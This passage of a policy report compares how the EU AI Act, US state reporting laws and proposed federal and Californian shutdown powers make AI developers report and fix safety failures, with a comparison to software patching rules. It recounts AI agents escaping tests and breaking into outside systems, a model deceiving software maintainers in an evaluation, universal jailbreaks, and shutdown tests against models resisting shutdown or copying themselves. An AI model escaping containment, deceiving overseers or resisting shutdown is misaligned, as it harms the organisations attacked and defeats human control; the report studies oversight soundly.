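Until an incident is resolved, the developer sends an update at least every four weeks. Once it is resolved, the developer has 60 days to send a final report.

OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July, so a five-day deadline would have fallen on 25 July. It learned of the Medicare breach sometime in August, so the same deadline would have fallen on 5 September at the latest, five days before OpenAI told the Australian government. However, reports under the Code go to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities, so a signatory could meet every deadline in the table without warning the organisation its agent had broken into.

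The Code also covers what to do about a risk before it causes harm. Each signatory decides in advance what level of systemic risk it will accept and writes down the criteria. If a model fails them, or will foreseeably fail them soon, the signatory must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and assess the risk again before it continues developing, selling or using the model.

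This rule is stronger than those in most company frameworks because it covers development as well as release and requires a new assessment after the repair. But it shares the main weakness of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework: the developer writes the criteria, applies them and carries out the new assessment, and the Code sets no fixed deadline for the repair.

The Commission can fine a company for breaking Article 55, but not merely for breaking the Code. A signatory that departs from the Code loses the easiest way of showing that it complied with Article 55. A developer that never signed has to show by other adequate means that it meets the same duties.

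The Act's requirements are sometimes confused with the Code's. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told journalists in Lisbon that the Act obliges developers of very capable models to have outside experts test them, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Article 55 requires the tests but does not specify who must run them. The rule on outside evaluators is in the Code, which allows exceptions, so a developer that has not signed the Code could contest her reading.

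### The Commission's powers

If the developer's own response is not good enough, the Commission can intervene. The Act sets out five steps, but the Commission need not take all of them.

| Step | Who decides | What they must show | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified alert (Article 90) | A majority of the scientific panel | Reason to suspect a concrete risk at EU level | None, either for the alert or for the Commission's response |
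| Information request (Article 91) | Commission | It needs the information to assess compliance | Each request sets one for the answer |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | AI Office, after consulting the AI Board | Earlier answers were insufficient, or there is a systemic risk to investigate | None for starting; each access request sets one for the developer |
| Measures (Article 93) | Commission | Depends on the measure | None in the article |
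| Fine (Article 101) | Commission | An intentional or negligent breach | At least 21 days for the developer to reply; normally five years to impose the fine |

The scientific panel consists of 60 independent specialists who advise the AI Office, according to the European Commission. Under *Article 90* in the Commission's official text, the panel has to give facts and reasons for an alert but does not have to prove that the risk is real. The Commission may then use its powers after informing the AI Board, on which the member states sit, but it is not required to act.

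UK AISI and CAISI have no right to trigger an alert. They depend on the panel, which may gather information on its own initiative, to read their reports. Companies that build products on someone else's model have a formal route, since the Act lets them lodge a complaint with the AI Office.

An information request is the first step that forces a developer to act. *Article 91* in the European Commission's text requires each request to state its purpose, set a deadline for the answer and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

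The European Commission has broader powers to evaluate models than the American and British testers do. *Article 92* of the AI Act allows it to request access to a model, including its source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which came into force in August, sets out the details. Access can extend to the weights, the servers that host the model and everything the developer's own employees can see. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would reveal what the evaluators were trying. It can fine a developer that refuses access.

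The Commission may hire independent experts for this work. When judging their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with developers over at least the previous 12 months. This precaution is sensible but may be awkward in such a small field. For example, METR reviewed the Hugging Face breach at OpenAI's request in August. The rule does not automatically exclude such experts, so the Commission will have to weigh their experience against their independence from the industry.

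### From a request to an order

*Article 93* in the European Commission's text lets the Commission "request" that a developer mitigate a risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The word "request" is misleading, because Article 101 allows fines for developers that do not comply.

On paper, the Commission needs less evidence to restrict or recall a model than to require a milder measure. To require a provider to mitigate a systemic risk, for example with a better filter, the Commission must have carried out its own evaluation, and that evaluation must have raised a "serious and substantiated concern". A report from UK AISI would not be enough by itself. To require a restriction or recall, the Commission has to find only that it is "necessary and appropriate", and the text does not mention an evaluation. In practice, a court would probably expect more, since EU law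 generally requires authorities to choose the mildest measure that works.

Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. This resembles the agreement that ended the Fable 5 ban in June, when the Commerce Department relied on promises from Anthropic, but the Commission must adopt a formal decision.

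The implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. The Commission must first find that there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, and that the developer appears on first examination to have broken the Act (a prima facie infringement). A developer might challenge such an order by arguing that Articles 90 to 93 do not mention interim measures and that the Commission therefore gave itself a power the Act does not contain. No court has yet decided this question.

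The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit only for companies with a turnover above €500 million. A start-up with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to €15 million, which is 15% of its turnover, and a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Withdrawing its best model may cost a large developer more than the maximum fine, so an order to withdraw is probably a bigger threat than the fine for an earlier breach.

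### One failed safeguard, step by step

Suppose UK AISI tests a model on sale in the EU and finds a universal jailbreak that lets anyone use the model to write working attacks on company networks. The institute tells the developer and publishes a short summary.

Article 55 applies at once. The developer has to assess and reduce the risk, but it may conclude that the risk is small because other models can write the same attacks, as Anthropic argued about Fable 5. If it has signed the Code, it has to compare the result with its own criteria. It also has to update the model report it has filed with the AI Office if the finding materially undermines its reasons for calling the risk acceptable. There is no fixed deadline for the repair.

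The AI Office may learn of the jailbreak from that update, the scientific panel or the newspapers. It then has complete discretion over how to respond. It can ask questions, call the developer informally or decide that other models are more urgent.

If the Office sends a formal request with a three-week deadline, the developer must reply fully and truthfully by then but does not yet have to fix anything. If the reply is inadequate, or the Office wants to investigate the risk itself, it can consult the Board and demand access to the model. The developer must then give the evaluators access, and they may reproduce the jailbreak.

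The Commission now has the evidence it needs to require mitigation, but again it may choose not to. It could ask the developer to add a stronger filter by a certain date or to limit advanced cyber functions to vetted users. Once it makes such a request, the procedure has all four marks of enforceability. Until then, the developer's obligation to fix this particular weakness is based on the general wording of Article 55.

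Article 93 does not require a retest after the developer installs the new filter. The Commission could choose to evaluate the model again, and the implementing regulation lets it reopen closed proceedings if measures prove ineffective.

If a criminal used the jailbreak against a hospital in the meantime, the incident rules would apply as well, and a signatory would have two or five days to report, depending on the damage. (A separate EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, has its own deadlines for flaws in software products.)

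### The first four months of enforcement

The Commission sent its first information requests in late August. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that they had gone to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August and separates those about safety from those about copyright and training data. According to Mondaq, more than 30 companies received the copyright requests alone, so the number of developers questioned about safety may have been much smaller.

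The compliance consultancy Nemko Digital reports that the Commission also wanted to know how developers had followed up safety recommendations from outside evaluators.

The summer's incidents then became the main concern. By late September, Google had also disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). OpenAI and Anthropic had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). On 9 October, the scientific panel held a special meeting about the loss of control over AI agents.

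On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, asking how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. This was 96 days after the Commission's powers began and 108 days after OpenAI publicly acknowledged its part in the Hugging Face breach. Virkkunen told the journalists in Lisbon that the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission still lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

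Her last remark points to a limit of any reporting rule. The Code's deadlines start when a developer becomes aware of an incident, so a company that monitors its agents badly gets more time to report than one that monitors them well. A regulator can correct this only by checking the company's monitoring, and such checks may have begun with the August requests.

The companies' answers arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers.

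By early December, the Commission had issued no publicly known order to repair, restrict or withdraw a model under these powers. It had not announced a fine or an evaluation of its own, and no qualified alert from the panel was public. Under the implementing regulation, the Commission opens proceedings in order to impose a fine, and it can use its other powers without opening them. The planned proceedings would therefore not necessarily lead to a repair.

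### Too slow and too few people?

The Commission took until November to ask detailed questions about events of the previous summer, whereas the US Commerce Department forced Fable 5 off the market in about a day. According to ECO, Virkkunen presented the slow start as normal procedure, saying that the first actions are always requests for information and that investigations can follow. The structured dialogue is optional, so it need not delay an urgent case.

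The slower procedure gives developers protections that Anthropic did not have in June. Before a fine, the developer sees the preliminary findings and the documents behind them, and has at least 21 days to reply. By comparison, the entire ban on Fable 5 lasted 18 days. These protections make it harder for officials to act on a rumour or a grudge. They are a good reason to take time over a fine, but a much weaker reason to delay requiring a fix, which the Commission can do separately.

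The interim measures partly address the complaint that the Act has no emergency procedure. They allow the Commission to act fast, but do not require it to, and they set no deadline for its decision. The Commission can also use them only when there is an apparent infringement. If a developer had followed every rule and its model still turned out to be dangerous, the Commission would have to rely on its ordinary power to restrict the model.

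The AI Office may also be too small. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff. Earlier in the year, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety. UK AISI's technical staff alone is more than twice as large.

When a member of the European Parliament asked about capacity, Virkkunen answered that information requests and, where necessary, access to models would become mandatory in August. The EU's cybersecurity agency also helps, and the Office can call on the panel and contractors. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building secure environments where it can test advanced models itself.

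With legal powers, officials no longer have to persuade reluctant companies to hand over documents. But the Commission would still need specialists like UK AISI's to read the documents and tell whether a safeguard works, for example when a developer claims to have fixed a jailbreak. Outside experts can probably do this for one or two investigations at a time, but not for every developer that received a request.

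### Does the Act cover a test that escapes?

The most serious legal objection comes from the lawyers in Constantin's article, who think the Act does not cover the escapes because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. In Punto Informatico, however, a Commission official said that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, which the official said had happened with Hugging Face.

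The Act's text gives the Commission some support, because Article 55 covers risks that may stem from a model's development, not only from its sale. Some of the models involved, including GPT-5.6 Sol, were products rather than laboratory prototypes, so it is hard to call all the tests pre-market. Bloomberg's sources suggest another argument, that the incidents show a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission's case is weakest for OpenAI's unreleased model.

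If the rules applied only after an escape, the Commission could punish a developer for a badly isolated test but could not require better isolation beforehand. The Commission seems to want more than that, since it asks in its requests whether models run in environments they cannot escape. A developer that believed the exemption covered its tests could refuse to answer and take the matter to court.

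The Act applies to foreign companies that offer models in the EU, and its fines depend on their worldwide turnover. President Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms, and a formal case against OpenAI and Anthropic could make that dispute worse. The Commission's best answer is that it has not singled them out. Virkkunen told the news agency dpa that several Chinese companies had also received binding requests (*KI-Angriffe*, 2026).

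However, the Commission can have a model withdrawn only from the European market. The developer could still sell it elsewhere and use it in its own laboratory, and an agent that escaped from there could reach a European server as easily as an American one. Recalling an open-weight model would achieve even less, because anyone who had already downloaded the weights could keep using them.

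## US state reporting laws and proposals for a power to stop

The US states that regulate advanced AI have mostly asked developers for information, whereas the European Commission can order a developer to withdraw a dangerous model from the EU market. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois enacted Senate Bill 315 (SB 315) in mid-2026. All three laws require developers to report certain incidents to a state office, but none requires them to fix the problems they report.

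After AI agents broke into other organisations' systems in the summer of 2026, politicians in Sacramento and Washington proposed giving officials the power to stop a model.

### Three laws from one template

The Illinois law closely follows the definitions and thresholds of the other two, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a note by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) describes California's law, which came first. That law covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue have the heaviest duties. They must publish a safety framework, review it every year, and publish the results of their safety assessments before each release. They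 must also send the state a summary of the risks of using their models internally, normally every three months.

SB 53 requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly, but it does not set a minimum level of safety. Catastrophic risks here are those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

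The law recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a model deceives its own developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
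|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; urgent notices go to an appropriate authority | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General |
| What the recipient does | Runs a reporting channel; may pass reports on within government | Registers developers, charges fees, issues regulations, publishes annual reports | Runs a reporting channel; publishes aggregated information on incidents |
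| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Yearly for large developers, from 2028 |

New York's reporting deadline runs from when a developer determines that an incident has occurred, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*. In March 2026 the state amended the RAISE Act to bring some key definitions into line with California's, but it kept its deadline shorter than California's (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026)). An earlier version let the Attorney General see developers' full safety protocols. A new office now receives developers' reports instead, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. That office probably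 has the most freedom to use what it learns, because it can write regulations. eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* gives the size of the penalties.

For Illinois, the deadlines and recipients come from *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*, a statement by Illinois Senate Democrats, who supported the bill. What counts as an incident there is less clear. MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* lists access to model weights, loss of control and any incident that signals a materially increased catastrophic risk, without saying that anyone has to be hurt. MS Law Group has probably just shortened the definitions, if they are as close to California's as Davis Wright Tremaine describes. Otherwise, the Illinois law would be much broader than California's.

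### Test results that have harmed nobody

SB 53 requires developers to report incidents to California within 15 days, but a jailbreak that a government tester reports to a developer doesn't count as an incident unless somebody has used it to cause serious harm. A finding that a model has a dangerous capability doesn't count either. If UK AISI showed that a model could attack a power company, the developer would not have to tell California.

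The fourth kind of incident comes closest to covering a test finding, because it doesn't require an injury. But the statute excludes deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it, and the behaviour must show a materially increased catastrophic risk. UK AISI's simulated supply-chain attacks with GPT-6 Astra would not qualify, because the evaluation was designed to elicit deception and because the model was deceiving the maintainers of a software project rather than OpenAI.

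The state can still learn of a worrying result, but more slowly. A large developer may have to mention it in the assessment it publishes before a release or in its quarterly summary of internal risks. The developer writes both documents and decides how much space to give each finding.

### What happens after a report

According to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal database, an incident report in California must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies as an incident, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The developer doesn't have to say what it has fixed or when it will make repairs.

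The Office of Emergency Services may then share the report with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The public cannot obtain it under the state's records law, so other developers whose models have the same weakness may not learn about it.

The state reporting laws have all four features of an enforceable procedure, but those features apply only to the report. A developer can meet its reporting duty by filing on time, even if it doesn't fix anything.

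The penalties are also small for the largest companies. A $1 million fine is 0.005% of annual revenue for a developer that earns $20 billion, and 0.2% for one that just reaches the $500 million threshold. A fine this size may be enough to make a company file a form, since filing costs almost nothing, but it would do much less to persuade the company to delay a launch.

SB 53 could indirectly require developers to fix problems. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, acknowledges that the law holds developers legally accountable to their own commitments. OpenAI, for example, promises in its framework to conduct a review if there is reasonable evidence that its safeguards are failing. If the company ignored such evidence, California's Attorney General could in principle take it to court. The strength of this requirement depends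 on what each developer has promised, and a developer that wants fewer obligations can write a vaguer framework.

The Attorney General would also have to find out about a violation. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, points out that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions. Illinois goes further than the other two states and will require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to hire an independent auditor every year (Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026)). An auditor could discover that a company had not made a promised repair, but a yearly audit is a slow way to catch this. The auditor also checks compliance with the law, which leaves the company free to set modest goals in its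 framework.

### California's first year

The Hugging Face breach was the first serious test of SB 53, California's law on catastrophic AI risk. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state concluded the attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The law therefore did not require a report on 2026's best-known case of AI agents escaping their test, even though many of the largest developers are based in California.

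Even if such breaches had counted, California's 15-day deadline would not have changed much. OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach in August and reported it on 10 September, so it would have missed that deadline only if it had discovered the breach before 26 August. It would have missed New York's 72-hour deadline even with a discovery on 31 August, because the report would have been due on 3 September. Under either law, OpenAI would have had to report to a state office but would have had no duty to tell Australia.

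In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) examine how California should implement SB 53. They describe the law mainly as a way to gather evidence for later policy. It relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and it allows government bodies to check their claims. They conclude that California will have to improve its ability to evaluate models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. One of the design choices they list for the start of implementation is how to sort incident reports.

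This is a fair defence of a modest law, because legislators who write detailed requirements too early may lock in measures that don't work. But a law meant to produce evidence works poorly if the year's most informative incidents fall below its threshold. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly anonymised summary of incidents, which should show how much evidence the law has produced. One of the Carnegie report's writers has since joined that office, and another has joined Anthropic.

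California can also sue AI developers. In the week of 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI to hold it legally responsible for cyberattacks by its agents, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. A court can order remedies that SB 53 does not provide, but usually long after the incident.

### Federal disclosure rules

Existing federal rules fill little of the gap. Under securities rules, a listed company must tell investors about a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. Privately held developers have no such duty, and a listed one might decide that a jailbreak, or even a break-in by its agent, is too small to affect its finances. The rule exists to protect shareholders, who may not be affected by a weakness that endangers other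 people until someone sues the company.

Congress also passed a law in 2022 on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, writes that four years later the definition of an incident serious enough to report was still not settled. She cites this as a warning to anyone who expects Congress to define a critical AI incident quickly.

### California's plan for an emergency shutdown

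In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required outside audits and a "kill switch" for the largest AI models. On 18 September 2026 he ordered state agencies to work out how to introduce some of the same measures (CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026)). His office announced the resulting report on 18 November (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026)). The Government Operations Agency wrote it with advice from four outside experts, including Alondra Nelson, who ran the White House science office under President Biden, and Gillian Hadfield, who studies AI law and alignment at Johns Hopkins University.

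A California proposal would let state officials order an immediate halt if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order once the danger had passed. The developer could ask a court for a temporary injunction, but the order would apply in the meantime. After each order, the Office of Emergency Services would investigate what had gone wrong and update its safety guidance.

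The developer would have the first responsibility for containing a dangerous model. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* reports that the state would step in only in exceptional cases where the company could not or would not act. Companies would work with their cloud providers to prepare containment protocols for stopping training, disabling agents and restricting access. Independent specialists would regularly test the protocols to make sure a model could not resist shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers.

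The tests may be more useful than the shutdown power. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI thought it had shut down all work with the models involved, but it had missed one version. An order to stop would not have helped with a model that OpenAI could not find. Rehearsing a shutdown beforehand might have revealed that the company didn't have a complete list of what was running.

The report accepts that a model already running on independent outside servers is hard to disable. For an open-weight model, the power would therefore be most useful before release.

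Other recommendations address the gaps in SB 53. The deadline for reporting critical incidents would drop from 15 days to 48 hours, or 24 hours for imminent catastrophic risks, and more types of incident would be covered. The state would set baseline standards, and licensed auditors would test models against them during training, development and use, then give regulators their unredacted findings. The state could then learn of a dangerous test result before anyone was hurt. Developers might also have to correct any breach of the standards, depending on how the legislature wrote them.

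CalMatters reports that the experts want the state to consider assigning auditors to companies, instead of letting companies hire their own. Rif Saurous of METR told a state senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories so that they get more work. California already has two laws on auditing, which Newsom signed in September. SB 813 creates a framework for independent audits, and AB 1405 sets up a register of auditors and rules on their independence (CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*).

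None of the new recommendations is law. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly when he takes office in January (Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026)).

### What Congress has before it

The most developed federal proposal began as the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on 4 June. Large developers would have to hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems. They could be fined up to $1 million per violation per day, so a month's delay could bring a fine of up to $30 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million for a single violation in California. The draft would put CAISI in charge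 and give it $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The article does not describe any power to halt a model.

The sponsors later split up the draft and introduced the part on catastrophic risk on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act. The act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", and a company that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties (WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026)). A new under secretary for AI security could license independent organisations to assess how companies respond to the risks they detect. This is one of the few provisions in these proposals that directly concern what a developer does after a bad result.

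The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to maintain a way to suspend or shut down their advanced systems, according to WLRN.

In October Senator Maria Cantwell published a framework with a wider reporting duty. Developers would have to report dangerous cyber capabilities, failures of critical safeguards, and loss of control over agents, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. They would therefore have to report some capability findings and safeguard vulnerabilities even if these had harmed nobody, which none of the three state laws clearly requires.

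The two companies with the most experience of being stopped, or of stopping themselves, have made their own proposals. OpenAI's June blueprint for a federal law would require CAISI to evaluate each model before release but would not let it block the release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. Khan observes that the requirement would bind companies only to the extent that CAISI had enough staff to keep up. She also points out that OpenAI never defines "severe risk", a term on which the duties to evaluate and several other provisions depend.

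Anthropic has privately shared a draft bill with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), outside evaluators would have to report any imminent risk the bill lists to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The government could block a model only if it posed a near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Even then, Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and no other federal agency could suspend it.

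| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Remedy | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's recommendations | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, or a serious risk of losing human control | State officials; the governor's announcement names no office | Immediate halt, or a milder measure if that is enough | Court challenge while the order applies |
| FRONTIER Act | Imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce secretary | Suspension or restriction of development | WLRN's summary mentions none |
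| Anthropic's draft | Near-term risk above a set number of victims or amount of damage, from three listed causes | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Block on release or use | The judge rules before any halt |
| OpenAI's blueprint | None | Nobody | None | Not needed |

Of these measures, Anthropic's proposed reporting duty for evaluators comes closest to giving testers an escalation path. A company may hesitate to report a catastrophic weakness in its own model, but the law would require an outside evaluator to report it. The duty would cover only imminent risks, however, so most of the jailbreaks that UK AISI has found would probably still be shared only with the developer.

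*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that by 17 September several bills from the original package had cleared the House Science Committee, but none had reached the House floor. Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a possible vote on a combined bill in December. Any bill that Congress does not pass by early January lapses, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, where Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Lau and colleagues think states may move faster than Congress.

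A federal law could also displace the state laws. The June draft would bar states from regulating how companies develop models for three years, and Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would become federal matters. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that consumer groups and the AFL-CIO trade union federation quickly attacked or questioned that part. Khan sees a timing problem in OpenAI's similar plan, because Congress can override state laws on the day it passes a bill, but standards, evaluation methods and qualified auditors take years to build. Until those exist, developers could have fewer working obligations than they do now. Illinois takes a more careful approach, described in Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. A state agency would have to designate a federal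 requirement as equivalent or stricter before compliance with it could satisfy the state's own.

### Would an emergency power be abused?

A power to stop a model at once is easy to misuse. "Imminent" and "serious" are matters of judgement, and Khan notes that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control. An official who disliked a company could find an expert to call its model dangerous. Under California's plan, the order would apply before a judge reviewed it, and a week offline during a launch could do a company lasting damage even if it won in court. The officials would be politicians or work for them. Newsom is widely expected to run for president, and a governor in that position might gain more from publicly shutting a model down than from having it fixed with little publicity.

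Defenders of a new power can reply that officials will stop models whether or not Congress passes a law allowing it, as the Commerce Department did with Claude Fable 5 in June. A statute would at least give developers a legal standard and a court in which to contest the decision. Without one, officials still have their existing powers, which Congress designed for other purposes.

I find this reply persuasive for a law that replaces the improvised powers, but much less so for one that only adds to them. The FRONTIER Act would give its new power to the commerce secretary, whose department already controls exports. A secretary who could not show an "imminent catastrophic risk" might send another export letter instead. California could not prevent that either, since a state has no authority over federal export controls. Of these proposals, only Anthropic's draft is known to bar the government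 from using the improvised powers.

Anthropic has an obvious interest in doing so, and its high threshold could leave a gap. Suppose an agent repeatedly hacked hospitals, causing a few million dollars in damage each time. Commerce would have to convince a judge that the same model might soon cause $1 billion in damage or injure more than 50 people. If it failed, no federal agency could suspend the model, even if the developer had done little or nothing to fix it. Lowering the threshold for milder measures, such as restricting agents' internet access, would let Commerce act in this case without making a complete shutdown easier.

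Whether a judge should rule before or after the halt depends partly on how fast the danger develops. Courts can issue temporary orders within hours, but a judge would need someone to explain the technical evidence. OpenAI's agent in September ran for more than two hours before staff stopped it, and no official could realistically have acted sooner. Requiring a court order first would lose little time if the developer had already contained the model and the dispute was about whether to let it back on the market. But even a few hours would matter if the developer had refused to act while an agent was still attacking other people's systems. California's approach, in which officials act first and a judge reviews the order afterwards, would then be safer.

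## How other industries make defects get fixed

California, New York and Illinois require AI developers to report serious incidents, but not to repair what caused them. Rules for software, aircraft and cars often require a repair. Some of these rules have been in force long enough to show how often the repairs happen.

### The voluntary channel for software flaws

Software companies learn of many flaws through coordinated vulnerability disclosure. A researcher tells the software's maker about a flaw privately and keeps it secret for a limited time, usually a few months, while the maker prepares a fix, or patch. The researcher can then publish the details. If the flaw affects several companies, a coordinator can inform them all. CERT/CC, a centre at the Software Engineering Institute, has done this since 1988, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who want something similar for AI.

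This is only a reporting channel, because the maker has no general legal duty to act on the report. In practice, the researcher's plan to publish works as a deadline. If the company has done nothing after three months, both its customers and attackers will know about the flaw.

A patch protects only the customers who install it, though, and many are slow to do so.

### Binding deadlines for US agencies

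In November 2021 CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, issued *BOD 22-01*, a binding operational directive that orders civilian federal agencies to fix certain flaws by a set date. The directive created a public catalogue of these "known exploited vulnerabilities". A flaw enters the catalogue if it has a standard identification number, attackers have used it, and a clear remedy exists. CISA chose this test because attackers had used less than 4% of known flaws. They used half of those within two days of disclosure.

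Agencies had two weeks to fix a recent flaw and six months to fix one given an ID number before 2021, unless CISA set a different date. CISA grants no waivers, and an agency that cannot fix a flaw in time must take the affected machine off its network. Agencies also report their progress to CISA, which sends a yearly status report to senior officials.

The directive therefore has a duty, a deadline and a named authority, but the consequence for missing the deadline is weak. SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* notes that the directive did not penalise agencies that did so.

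It still seems to have worked, at least in part. *KEV Catalog Reaches 1000*, by Goldstein, Cardona and Beardsley, gives CISA's own figures for roughly the first two years. The share of catalogued flaws that stayed exposed for 45 days or more fell by 72% at federal agencies. It fell by 31% among state and local governments and infrastructure operators that used CISA's scanning service but did not have to obey the directive. Both groups could read the catalogue, so the gap between them is more informative about the directive's effect than either figure alone.

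CISA measured its own programme's success, but an outside study points the same way. *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024) used scans of more than a million organisations worldwide by the security company Bitsight. The scans covered about a fifth of the catalogue and only internet-facing systems. Federal agencies fixed 63% more of the flaws by CISA's deadline than other organisations did, a difference of about 15 percentage points. For critical flaws with a one-week deadline, agencies fixed 53.6% on time and other organisations fixed 34.2%.

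Some of Edwards's other figures make the catalogue look more effective than it probably is. Organisations took a median of 174 days to fix a catalogued flaw and 621 days to fix any other. But nearly 60% of the catalogued flaws were critical, compared with 30% of the rest, and organisations fix critical flaws faster anyway. They fixed catalogued critical flaws 2.6 times as fast as other critical flaws, and there was almost no difference among flaws of medium severity.

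These results bear on the argument that companies will fix serious problems without a duty to do so. A private company faces many of the same attackers as a federal agency and can read the same catalogue for free, yet it is less likely to make the repair on time. The comparison is imperfect because agencies also get help and dashboards from CISA, and a private company has no particular reason to meet a deadline that doesn't apply to it. In these cases the patch also already exists, whereas an AI developer usually has to invent one.

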